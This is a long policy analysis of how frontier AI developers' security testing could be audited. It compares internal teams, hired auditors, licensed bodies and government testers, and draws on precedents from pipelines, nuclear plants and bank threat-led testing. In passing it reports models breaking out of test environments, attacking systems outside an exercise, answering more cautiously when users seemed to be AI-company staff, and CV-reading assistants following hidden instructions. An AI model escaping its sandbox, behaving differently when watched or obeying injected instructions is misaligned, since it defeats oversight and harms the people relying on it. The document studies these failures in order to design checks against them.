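The developers can reasonably defend the tests themselves, because they need to know what a model can do before they release it, and safeguards would hide this. The incidents are also weak evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic found that the filters on its released models would have blocked its three main cases. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the set-up that customers use cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the exercise by more than 99 per cent.

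It is harder to say how common such incidents are. Anthropic found its cases because it searched, and its first search missed one. A developer that never searched would have nothing to disclose and might look safer. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving at major AI companies, and that it wants developers to log them systematically and investigate the worst. Until developers do this, nobody can calculate an industry-wide rate or reliably rank companies by the number of incidents they have disclosed.

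The cases also don't show whether detailed rules work better than general duties, because no developer was subject to detailed rules. It is easy to see afterwards that someone should have tested Anthropic's connection, but a real statute would have had its own mistakes, and the developers might have focused on whatever it required.

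## Who should check the developer's tests?

Four kinds of checker can review a developer's security tests: a separate team inside the company, an auditor the company hires, a licensed independent body, and government testers. Six American technology companies have promised the White House to have an internal team and an outside auditor in place by 31 December 2026. Three bills in Congress would go further by bringing in licensed bodies or the government.

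### What each checker can see and do

| Checker | Access | Expertise | Speed | Independence | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own separate team | Potentially everything, including models still in training | Knows the model and its tools best | Can react the same day | Weak, because it shares an employer with the people it checks | The developer |
| Auditor the developer hires | Whatever the contract allows | Varies, and the developer judges it | Days to months, often tied to the launch date | Weak if the developer can replace it | The developer |
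| Licensed independent body | The law can require it | The licence can set a minimum | Depends on how many bodies exist | Stronger if somebody else assigns the work | Usually developers, directly or through a levy |
| Government testers | Voluntary in the US and UK, though the European Commission can demand it | Strong on weapons and espionage, but hard to recruit | Up to 30 days' early access under the US executive order | Independent of the developer, but not of politicians | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy |

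An internal team is most likely to be present when a test goes wrong, while an outside auditor might learn of the problem months later. But OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym run continue after an alert, so an internal team needs clear instructions on when to stop a test, the authority to stop it, and a manager who isn't responsible for the launch date.

The tester's identity may also affect how the model behaves. In August, Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an internal team might see slightly safer behavior than customers do. Any tester can reduce this problem by posing as a customer.

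Government testers have the advantage when a test requires secret knowledge. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed in October that both the government and outside groups test frontier models continuously. A committee aide quoted in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) suggested that testing whether a model can help design a nuclear or biological weapon might need national security experts, while private testers might have expertise in whether agents deceive their operators or escape a test environment. By the same reasoning, intelligence agencies are well placed to test offensive hacking because they know what real attackers can do, but they have no such advantage in testing whether an assistant that reads CVs will follow instructions hidden in them.

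### When the developer chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be. Suppose it makes a profit of 1 million a year from one developer, which renews the contract each year with probability r. If the chance of the next renewal is s, the auditor can expect

s / (1 − r)

further years of work. With s and r both at 90 per cent, that is nine years. If a critical report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 50 per cent and leaves later ones unchanged, the figure falls to five. The critical report therefore costs the auditor 4 million in expected profit. The numbers are invented, but any auditor whose client can leave faces some loss of this kind.

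A developer can also get a lenient audit from an honest auditor. The developer can interview several firms and hire the one whose usual method is least likely to find the model's weaknesses. It can limit the contract to five days or to one version of the model, or keep the right to decide what the auditor publishes.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress addresses only part of this. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the results. In the example, the auditor receives the same fee this year whatever it finds, so this condition would not address the 4 million.

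If a regulator assigned auditors to developers, an auditor's next job would no longer depend on pleasing the developer. But the regulator would have to know which auditors are competent to test which systems, and a poor match could waste weeks.

Pooled fees help for a similar reason. Each developer pays into a common fund, and the fund pays the auditors. Pooling does little by itself if each developer still picks its own auditor, because it then decides who gets the money. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American brokerage industry regulates itself. Brokers pay fees to that authority but can't replace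 it with a more lenient one. A similar body for AI would stop a single developer from dismissing a strict tester, but developers could still weaken the body together if they controlled its board.

Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a combination of these remedies on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central pool, and a second team repeated some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

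The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Checking the first team's work was also easier than it would be in AI, because the second team could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument, while two competent red teams can get different results from the same model. To check an AI auditor in this way, a regulator would need the auditor to keep its attacks and logs so that somebody else could rerun the tests.

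Accreditation is a weaker remedy because it mainly tests competence. The payment-card industry's standards council had approved four of the scanning services that Rahaman and colleagues tried, and all four certified a shop that still had at least seven detectable flaws. The council could have caught this by sending its own test shops to the services it approved. An AI regulator could likewise give auditors a system with planted weaknesses before renewing their accreditation.

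Liability for missed faults would make leniency expensive for auditors. If a missed fault had a 5 per cent chance of leading to a successful claim, damages would have to exceed 80 million to outweigh the 4 million in lost profit. A small specialist firm could not pay that without insurance. The firm might also write narrower conclusions with more caveats, which would protect it but give readers less information.

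Supporters of licensed bodies put more faith in competition. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, which supports such a system, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that laws can't keep up with AI but "a competitive market of independent verifiers" can. Competition should make auditors faster and cheaper. It will make them stricter only if whoever chooses the auditor wants strictness, so strictness would depend mostly on Freedman's other condition, that verifiers be accountable for real-world outcomes. But catastrophes may be so rare that careless verifiers go undetected until one happens.

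### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both signed the EU's Code of Practice. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document, with one page for signatures. The accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models.

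| Layer | What the accord asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Which tests to run, how often, and what result is acceptable |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Whether the team can stop a test or a release |
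| Independent external auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls are working | The auditor's access, time, qualifications and right to publish |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other layers and see that the company fixes problems | What happens if the committee and management disagree |

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and acknowledged in the text that legislators might eventually turn the measures into law.

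The original document had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies agreed to on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditor has no deadline for finishing.

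The auditors will therefore start up to a month before the companies have to set the standards. At first, an auditor can check whether controls exist and whether staff use them, but it may have no agreed level of performance to judge them against. Each company will write its own standards, so an auditor could truthfully confirm that a company meets an undemanding standard, much as a developer in California can comply with a vague framework.

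The scope of the audit is just as uncertain. The accord's list of risks mostly covers what a model might do, so an auditor could test only offensive capability and never try to manipulate the model with hidden instructions. The auditor could also examine the released model but not the test environments, even though every incident that prompted the accord's wording about hacking began in a test. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord does not require auditors to be assigned to companies, paid from pooled fees or accredited.

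The accord is still better than no outside checks. A board that receives a critical audit report can no longer say it didn't know about the problem, and an injured third party could later use the report in a negligence claim.

### Three bills and the power to stop a release

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares three proposed federal laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

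| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsor** | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Trahan |
| **Who tests** | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| **Who can stop a release** | The Commerce Secretary can block it | Nobody can release a model without approval | The government can block a dangerous model |
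| **Binding federal safety standards** | Yes | A licence is required for release | No |

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. In the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Sara Jacobs objects that companies "write their own rules while their own models break out of test environments". Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wants "an outside set of eyes" on their work. Outside evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which matters because a model can do harm without reaching a customer. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would give developers a reason to want a strict evaluator, because they would have to pay for faults it missed.

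Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act differs most in what happens when the checker is slow. If a law lets officials block a release, developers can go ahead unless officials act in time, so an overworked regulator would let dangerous models through. If the law requires approval, developers have to wait, and the same regulator would hold back harmless models. A queue like the one for FIPS 140 certificates, which can last well over a year, would make a licensing law close to a ban. Schiff had also praised putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

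The FRONTIER Act would set no binding standards, so officials would have to argue that a particular model is dangerous without a failed test to settle the matter. This approach would suit a field in which experts still disagree about good tests, but it would also put the burden of proof on a regulator that knows less than the developer. A coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asks the Senate for mandatory independent audits and for standards set by the government rather than the companies. The Act would not meet the demand for government standards.

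ARI had also criticised the version introduced in July, objecting in a statement that a private market of assessors would take years to set up, while the bill would override state laws immediately. The revised bill has dropped that override, but the objection about time still applies to any plan that depends on private verifiers, including the MONITOR Act.

Government testing would not necessarily start sooner. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month delay the draft's biggest problem. The rapid progress on a simulated attack that the NCSC reported in March took about as long. But hiring evaluators would take the government much of that time, even if the Act set an earlier start date.

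Anthropic's draft uses the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as California's SB 53. But it would allow a block only if the risk is foreseeable and imminent and comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. A company spokesperson called the proposals sensible. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. Testers would struggle to show that a risk is imminent, because they can show that a model is able to carry out an attack but seldom that somebody is about to use it for one.

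A state may act before Congress does. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the Massachusetts Senate voted in July to require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to outside testing for catastrophic dangers. The House version of the bill does not contain this requirement, and both chambers must agree by 5 January 2027 or start again.

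### Can auditors keep up?

Outside reviewers have so far worked with little time and few people. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, and three investigators spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. METR based its first review of Anthropic's risk report on a document the company had written. However, a three-month audit of Astra would have described a model that was no longer the newest, because OpenAI published Astra's system card in September and AISI had already tested the model's successor by 1 December.

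Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced. All four levels would probably satisfy the White House Accord's request for an external auditor, so companies would tell the public much more if they named the level of their audit.

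Better access would help auditors, but documents alone are not enough. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as one with none. Auditors mainly need to question the staff, who know which documents matter.

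Chiodo expects auditors who work alongside a company's staff to make friends there and find it harder to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would face the same risk, even though the company would not pay them. Moving evaluators between companies every year or so would limit the risk, but it would also lose some of what they had learned about each company's systems.

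People qualified to check developers' tests are scarce. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. A government that placed ten evaluators in each of the accord's six signatories would need 60 people, and would have to recruit many of them from the companies they would be checking. It could do this, with difficulty, for a few frontier developers, but not for hundreds of firms that build products on other companies' models. Those firms will have to rely on cheaper, more standardised tests.

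### Secrets, security and delay

Developers have legitimate secrets, and competitors could learn from an audit report how a model works, or criminals how to attack it. Amodei's proposal would therefore let Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material from evaluators' reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any such right defeats the purpose, and Edwards expects redaction to become a political and commercial question. Anthropic's heavy redactions to one of METR's assessments support their concern, because readers can't judge whether the redactions were justified. A law could protect real secrets by giving the regulator the full report and letting it, rather than the developer, decide what to leave out of the public version.

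Giving auditors access to a model also gives thieves more ways to steal its weights. Storing the weights at a government agency is not necessarily safer, as the breach at the US Office of Personnel Management showed. Evaluators can avoid most of this risk by running the model on the developer's own machines instead of copying it. They would then depend on the developer to connect them to the right model with the safeguards they requested, so they would need a way to verify the set-up themselves.

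Delay is the most persuasive objection to reviewing products that change often. If a supplier updates its product every six weeks, a 30-day review of each update would take more than two-thirds of the time between releases. Evaluators who work inside the company can start while the model is still in training, which shortens the wait before release. They can also leave small updates to automated checks and save the full review for a new model or a change in what an agent is allowed to do. Some delay would remain, but a law that allowed none would let the developer release the model before the checker had finished.

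## What happened when other industries loosened or tightened their testing rules?

American regulators have made their rules for pipelines and nuclear plants more flexible. New York's financial regulator tightened its rules by making a yearly penetration test compulsory, and the US health department has proposed to do the same. These regulators rarely measured whether security improved afterwards. The best figure for a flexible law comes from pollution control. Laws that only required factories to make plans cut toxic releases by about 30 per cent, but the effect lasted only about six years.

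### Pipelines: a detailed rule that lasted a year

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the US agency that screens airline passengers, is also responsible for pipeline security. Until 2021 it gave pipeline operators only voluntary cybersecurity guidelines and did not track who followed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026). In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. The attack shut down 5,500 miles of fuel pipeline for a week.

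TSA responded with two emergency directives for the most critical pipelines, which it could issue without public consultation. The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, describes both in *Ratification of Security Directives* (2023). The first, in May, required operators to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, assess their own practices and report incidents. The second, in July, was much more prescriptive. It listed protective measures that operators had to install and required an annual third-party review of each operator's network design.

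Operators complained that many of these measures were unworkable on their systems, according to Data Protection Report's *TSA transitions to results based approach in revised pipeline cybersecurity directive* (2022). Dragos (2023), which sells security for industrial equipment, gives the example of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Much pipeline equipment could not easily support it. TSA had also restricted who could see the directive, so operators could not freely show it to the contractors and vendors they relied on.

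In July 2022, a year after issuing the detailed directive, TSA (2022) replaced it with a performance-based version. The new version required operators to achieve four outcomes: keep their industrial controls running safely if an intruder got into the office network, keep unauthorised users out of critical systems, monitor those systems continuously, and install software patches according to risk. Each operator wrote a plan for achieving these outcomes and had to follow it once TSA approved it.

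Some of the testing requirements remained specific. Under TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024), operators had to assess at least a third of their measures each year and all of them within three years. They also had to review their network design every two years and include methods such as penetration testing and red-teaming in their assessments. The directive left operators to propose what the testers would attack and for how long, but TSA had to approve the assessment plan every year.

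An approved plan works like a detailed rule written for one company. TSA (2026) says that such a plan gives the agency and the operator an agreed standard for inspections. Under California's SB 53, no official has to approve a developer's framework or later changes to it, while a pipeline operator needs TSA's approval for any permanent change to its approved measures. The operator can make the change first and apply within 50 days, so it doesn't have to choose between patching and staying approved, as happened under FIPS 140.

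There is little evidence on whether either version made pipelines safer. The department's internal watchdog, DHS OIG (2023), audited the 2021 directives and thought they should improve security if operators carried them out, but found that TSA had not made sure all operators did so on time. HSToday reports that TSA did not follow up on operators' own assessments of whether their security worked, because it had no formal system for doing so. The flexible version relies more on these assessments, so failing to follow up on them would do more damage.

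According to ITPro's *TSA failed to meet pipeline cybersecurity recommendations, says US government watchdog*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in January 2024 that TSA's directives did not align with leading practices against ransomware, the threat that had prompted them. GAO found that by November 2024 the department had fully implemented only one of six recommendations and had not implemented four.

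That month, TSA (2024) proposed a permanent rule that would keep the flexible approach. It would cover about 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators and cost an estimated $2.14 billion over ten years, or about $7 million per operator. The Congressional Research Service reports that TSA had not finalised the rule by June 2026, five years after the attack. In the meantime, the agency kept renewing its emergency directives. Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025) describes one that took effect in May 2025.

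TSA's crude first directives may have been worth having for a year, provided the agency was willing to replace them. It wrote them within weeks of a serious attack, when it could not have reviewed a separate plan for every operator. The flexible version that replaced them was also meant to preserve improvements that operators had already made.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted. American plants already had to follow many detailed rules, mostly about equipment. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that the industry and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had come to treat compliance with those rules as if it were safety, and had paid too little attention to the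 people running the plants.

The NRC first responded with new rules requiring changes to instruments, emergency procedures and operator training. The power companies also founded their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to examine each plant. The institute shares each plant's grade with the companies' chief executives, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

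The NRC began to loosen its approach more than a decade later. A 1991 rule on maintenance, which took effect in 1996, let each plant set its own reliability goals for important equipment and monitor whether the equipment met them. In 2000 the NRC began using performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, to help decide how closely to inspect each plant.

Significant events at American reactors fell from about 2.4 per reactor in 1985 to 0.1 in 1997. Most of this drop came before the maintenance rule took effect, so the flexible rules can't have caused it. The additional detailed rules, better training and the industry's own inspections came at about the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the figures how much each one contributed.

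The indicators also missed serious corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the pressurised water. All the plant's indicators had been in the best category, because none of them measured corrosion of the lid.

### New York and the health department turn to fixed tests

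New York's 2017 cybersecurity rule let banks, insurers and other financial firms choose between effective continuous monitoring and periodic testing, which meant a penetration test every year and a vulnerability assessment every six months. The state's Department of Financial Services explained that monitoring had to detect weaknesses and malicious activity continuously, so occasional manual checks of the logs did not count. A firm with a good monitoring system could still go years without a penetration test.

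The department removed this choice in November 2023. Since April 2024, it has required all but the smallest firms to have a penetration test at least once a year, from both inside and outside the network. The department argued that attackers had become more sophisticated and that protective measures had become cheaper and easier to obtain. It has not shown whether firms suffered fewer break-ins after the change.

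New York now prescribes how often firms must test but leaves most of the test itself open. The rule requires a qualified tester, who may be an employee, and ties the test to the firm's own risk assessment. It doesn't set a minimum number of days or specify how skilled an attacker the tester must imitate, so a firm can still commission an easy test.

The US health-data security rule, which dates from 2003, requires organisations as different as hospital chains and single-dentist practices to assess their own risks. Some measures, including encryption, are "addressable": an organisation can use an alternative, or sometimes omit the measure, if it documents why the measure would not be reasonable. The rule requires periodic evaluations but doesn't mention penetration tests.

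*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research organisation RAND, reports that small providers struggled to carry out the risk assessments. The health department at first relied mainly on organisations' assessments of themselves, and when it began to audit a sample, it found widespread violations. The rule covers more than a million organisations, but the number of investigators fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023. At one point there were 60, or about one for every 17,000 organisations.

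In January 2025 the department proposed a much more prescriptive rule. It would make nearly all the measures compulsory, with a vulnerability scan every six months and a penetration test and compliance audit every year. The department estimated the first-year cost at about $9 billion, and hospital groups asked the government to withdraw the proposal. The government's regulatory agenda set a May 2026 target for the final rule. The proposal allowed about eight months between publication and compliance, so even a rule published on time would have produced no measured results by early December.

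The proposal makes sense for a regulator with so few staff, because checking the date of a test is much quicker than checking the quality of a clinic's risk assessment. But if a million organisations needed a test every year, there would be a large market for cheap tests, and some of the services that scanned online shops for the payment-card industry certified shops with serious flaws. The department would still need enough skilled staff to check a sample of the tests.

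### Bank tests with a fixed procedure and a changing attack

Some banks must undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the criminals or foreign states most likely to attack that bank. The Bank of England launched its version, CBEST, in 2014. Supervisors choose which institutions take part, and in practice a bank can hardly refuse. The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018, but national authorities could decide whether to adopt it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, then made threat-led tests compulsory for selected financial institutions.

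| Stage | What DORA and its technical rules fix | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The authority selects the institution, which must be tested at least every three years on live systems that support critical functions | Which functions to test, subject to the authority's approval |
| Threat intelligence | An outside provider studies likely attackers, and the institution chooses at least three scenarios | Who the attackers are and what methods they use |
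| Attack | At least 12 weeks of active testing, without warning the institution's defenders | The testers' route, which they can change as they learn |
| Closure | Written reports, a joint review by attackers and defenders, and a plan for repairs | How to repair each weakness |

The law does not set a pass mark. After the test, the authority attests that the institution carried it out properly, but does not certify that the institution is secure. The attestation allows authorities in other EU countries to accept the result instead of ordering another test. An institution can use its own testers if the authority approves, but it must use outside testers for every third test. The largest banks must use outside testers every time.

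This model avoids the main weakness of a fixed list of attacks. If criminals start using cloned voices to trick bank staff, the next intelligence report can include the method, and testers can try it without a change to the law. DORA also requires banks to do more than run a few hours of simple attacks.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs a physical version of the same exercise at American nuclear plants. At least once every three years, a trained team stages a mock assault on each plant while the guards try to stop it. The NRC sets the attackers' assumed numbers, weapons and skills in a description that it keeps largely secret and can revise.

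The Bank of England's published summaries of CBEST results repeatedly list basic faults, such as weak passwords and staff accounts with too much access. The tests find problems that banks' ordinary controls missed. The summaries don't show whether tested banks suffer fewer break-ins than others. That comparison would be difficult because supervisors select the most important banks for testing, and those banks also attract the most capable attackers.

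Threat-led tests are also slow and need scarce specialists. The supplier that updates its CV assistant every six weeks would release about two new versions during a 12-week attack, and preparation takes further months. Threat-led testing therefore suits an organisation and its critical systems better than a single version of an AI product.

### How broad principles and a fixed test failed

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) relied heavily on broad principles, such as a duty to maintain adequate financial resources, though it also had a long rulebook. It supervised Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that depended on short-term borrowing from financial markets. When that borrowing dried up in 2007, customers queued to withdraw their savings, and the government had to rescue the bank.

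An internal review found that the FSA had allowed up to three years between full assessments of Northern Rock, the longest interval in its system, and had not given the bank a programme of risks to correct. In March 2009 the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". His explanation puts too much blame on bankers' characters. A supervisor who had asked how the bank would survive a few months without new borrowing could have used the existing principle to demand changes.

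The detailed rules did not prevent Northern Rock's failure either. In June 2007, just before the crisis, the FSA allowed the bank to use a new method to calculate how much capital it needed. The method lowered the requirement, and the bank announced a higher dividend. Capital rules covered the risk that borrowers would default on their mortgages, but the bank's most urgent danger was running out of cash. After the crisis, the FSA questioned banks' business plans more closely. The Bank of England later introduced regular stress tests, in which it chooses an imaginary crisis and banks must show they could survive it.

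Volkswagen cheated on a fixed test that was used to enforce an outcome-based rule. American law limited how much nitrogen oxide a car could emit, and officials checked this by running cars through a published pattern of speeds in a laboratory. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as the speed pattern and a steering wheel that hardly moved, and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

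Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They published their results in 2014, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating to US regulators in September 2015. The US Environmental Protection Agency then told manufacturers it would add tests under other driving conditions. In 2017, the EU introduced road tests for new models, in which the route, traffic and weather can vary within limits.

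After the Volkswagen scandal, regulators kept the numerical limits but made the test harder for a car's software to detect. A broader rule also helped authorities punish the company. American law banned "defeat devices", which weaken emission controls in normal driving, without listing every form they could take. Volkswagen had therefore broken the law even though its cars passed the prescribed test. In 2017 it agreed to pay a criminal fine of $2.8 billion.

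### Planning laws that worked for about six years

The economist Lori Bennear measured the effect of process-based rules in a 2007 study, *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* Fourteen US states had passed laws that required factories to examine how they used toxic chemicals and plan ways to use or release less. The laws generally did not require a specific reduction, and many did not require factories to carry out their plans.

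Bennear used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes at those covered by the laws with changes at those in other states. The covered plants reduced their toxic releases by about 30 per cent more. They were also more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source. After about six years, the difference was no longer statistically detectable.

The study shows that a duty to plan can change what firms do, because managers sometimes find cheap improvements once they have to look for them. The effect may have faded because factories had already made those improvements, or because the yearly plan had become a routine form. AI developers are unlikely to run out of useful things to find, because new models keep creating new weaknesses. But their yearly risk analyses could lose their value if the paperwork becomes routine, as may have happened with the factories' plans.

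Bennear could measure the effect because a federal law required plants in every state to report the quantities of toxic chemicals they released. The self-reported figures may contain errors, but they used the same units. No comparable count exists for successful attacks on AI systems. If a state required AI developers to plan their security tests, researchers could count the plans but would struggle to tell whether the systems had become more secure.

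### What RAND found in seven security regimes

Mitch and colleagues compared seven US security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical plants, the electricity grid, health data and defence contractors. They identified four things a regime needs: capable leadership, clear requirements, checks on compliance and a way to enforce the rules. When one of these was weak, more firms failed to comply.

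| Weak element | Regime | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | FedRAMP's approval of cloud services | Delays led some federal agencies to use services that FedRAMP had not approved |
| Up-to-date requirements | Chemical plants | The government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for more than ten years, and some plants found it irrelevant |
| Independent checks | Defence contractors | Contractors vouched for their own compliance until audits in 2019 found missing safeguards |
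| Enforcement | Electricity grid | Some companies did not fully follow voluntary standards, and Congress made standards enforceable in 2005 |

The chemical-plant case shows that flexible rules can still go out of date. The rules set 18 security objectives and let each plant decide how to meet them, but plants still needed guidance on what counted as enough, and that guidance became outdated. Congress then let the government's authority to enforce the rules expire in 2023.

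The defence department responded to the audits by strengthening its checks, and many contractors now need an independent third-party assessment before they can win a contract. Self-assessment failed both in defence, where the rules specified the safeguards in some detail, and in health care, where the rule left much more to each organisation. This is among the most useful findings for AI because the two kinds of rule were quite different.

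RAND's findings are more about compliance than security. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that public data were too limited for firm conclusions about which approach protects systems best. All the regimes had each of the four elements to some degree, so the comparison can't show how a regime would do without one of them. The researchers identified where particular regimes failed, but found no single best form of rule. One security manager told them that detailed rules for protecting classified information were easier to follow because they were unambiguous. Other interviewees found prescriptive rules too rigid, and one expert warned that firms could mistake a completed checklist for security.

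### How well the comparisons fit AI

Regulators in older industries mostly knew what harm they were trying to prevent. Engineers understood how a reactor core could melt, and chemists could measure nitrogen oxide in exhaust. Mitch and colleagues point out that there was little precedent for how a security failure at an AI company could cause widespread harm. The break-ins during the 2026 tests have since provided some examples, but they did limited damage and may be a poor guide to what more capable models could do.

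Older industries also changed more slowly. The NRC took about 20 years after Three Mile Island to move to its new system of inspections, and many of the same reactors were still running when it did. DORA's three-year testing interval is reasonable for a bank whose main systems may last a decade. AI models went from never solving AISI's hardest simulated network to solving it in every completed run within a year. If an AI regulator moved at the NRC's pace, developers would have withdrawn the models its rules were written for long before the rules were finished.

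Bank and pipeline security are closer to AI in one respect, because they also face attackers who study the defences and change their methods. Threat-led testing is therefore a better precedent for attacks on AI systems than most equipment rules, which deal with hazards such as corrosion that don't adapt to inspection. However, bank testers can usually prove that they reached a system, while AI testers often have only a success rate.

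The regulator's expertise matters too. The NRC inherited experts from the government programme that had developed nuclear power. TSA had far less expertise, and in 2014 its pipeline security branch had the equivalent of one full-time employee. TSA later wrote measures that pipeline equipment could not easily support. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at judging companies' practices than at writing detailed rules. TSA's experience only partly supports this, because it wrote poor detailed rules but also failed to follow up on companies' own assessments. An AI regulator that lacks expertise could therefore struggle with either approach.

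## How can a testing rule be written so that it keeps up?

TSA could replace its first detailed pipeline rules within a year because it had issued them as emergency directives. A legislature that writes a test into a statute may need years to change it. The legislature can avoid some of that delay by deciding at the outset which parts of the testing duty stay fixed, who may change the rest, and which events require a firm to test again.

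### A goal in the statute and methods in guidance

The legislature can enact a short binding duty, such as "the provider shall test whether outsiders can manipulate the system", and let a minister or regulator publish and revise the testing methods. The UK is taking this route for AI incidents. On 19 October 2026, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. It plans to follow this with industry consultation and secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers granted by an act. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the government wants the bill to cover near misses as well as serious incidents. That could include a test in which a model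 reached the internet but harmed nobody, an event that California's SB 53 doesn't cover.

The legislature gives up some control in return. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the success of mandatory reporting will depend on which organisations it covers, what counts as "frontier" and how the law defines an incident. If ministers decide all of this later, Parliament will have voted for a reporting duty without knowing who must comply with it.

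The guidance can also arrive late, as the European standards for Article 15 have, or go out of date, as it did for American chemical plants. A statute can reduce the risk from late guidance by setting a deadline and naming a simple default test that applies if the regulator misses the deadline.

### A fixed minimum with open methods above it

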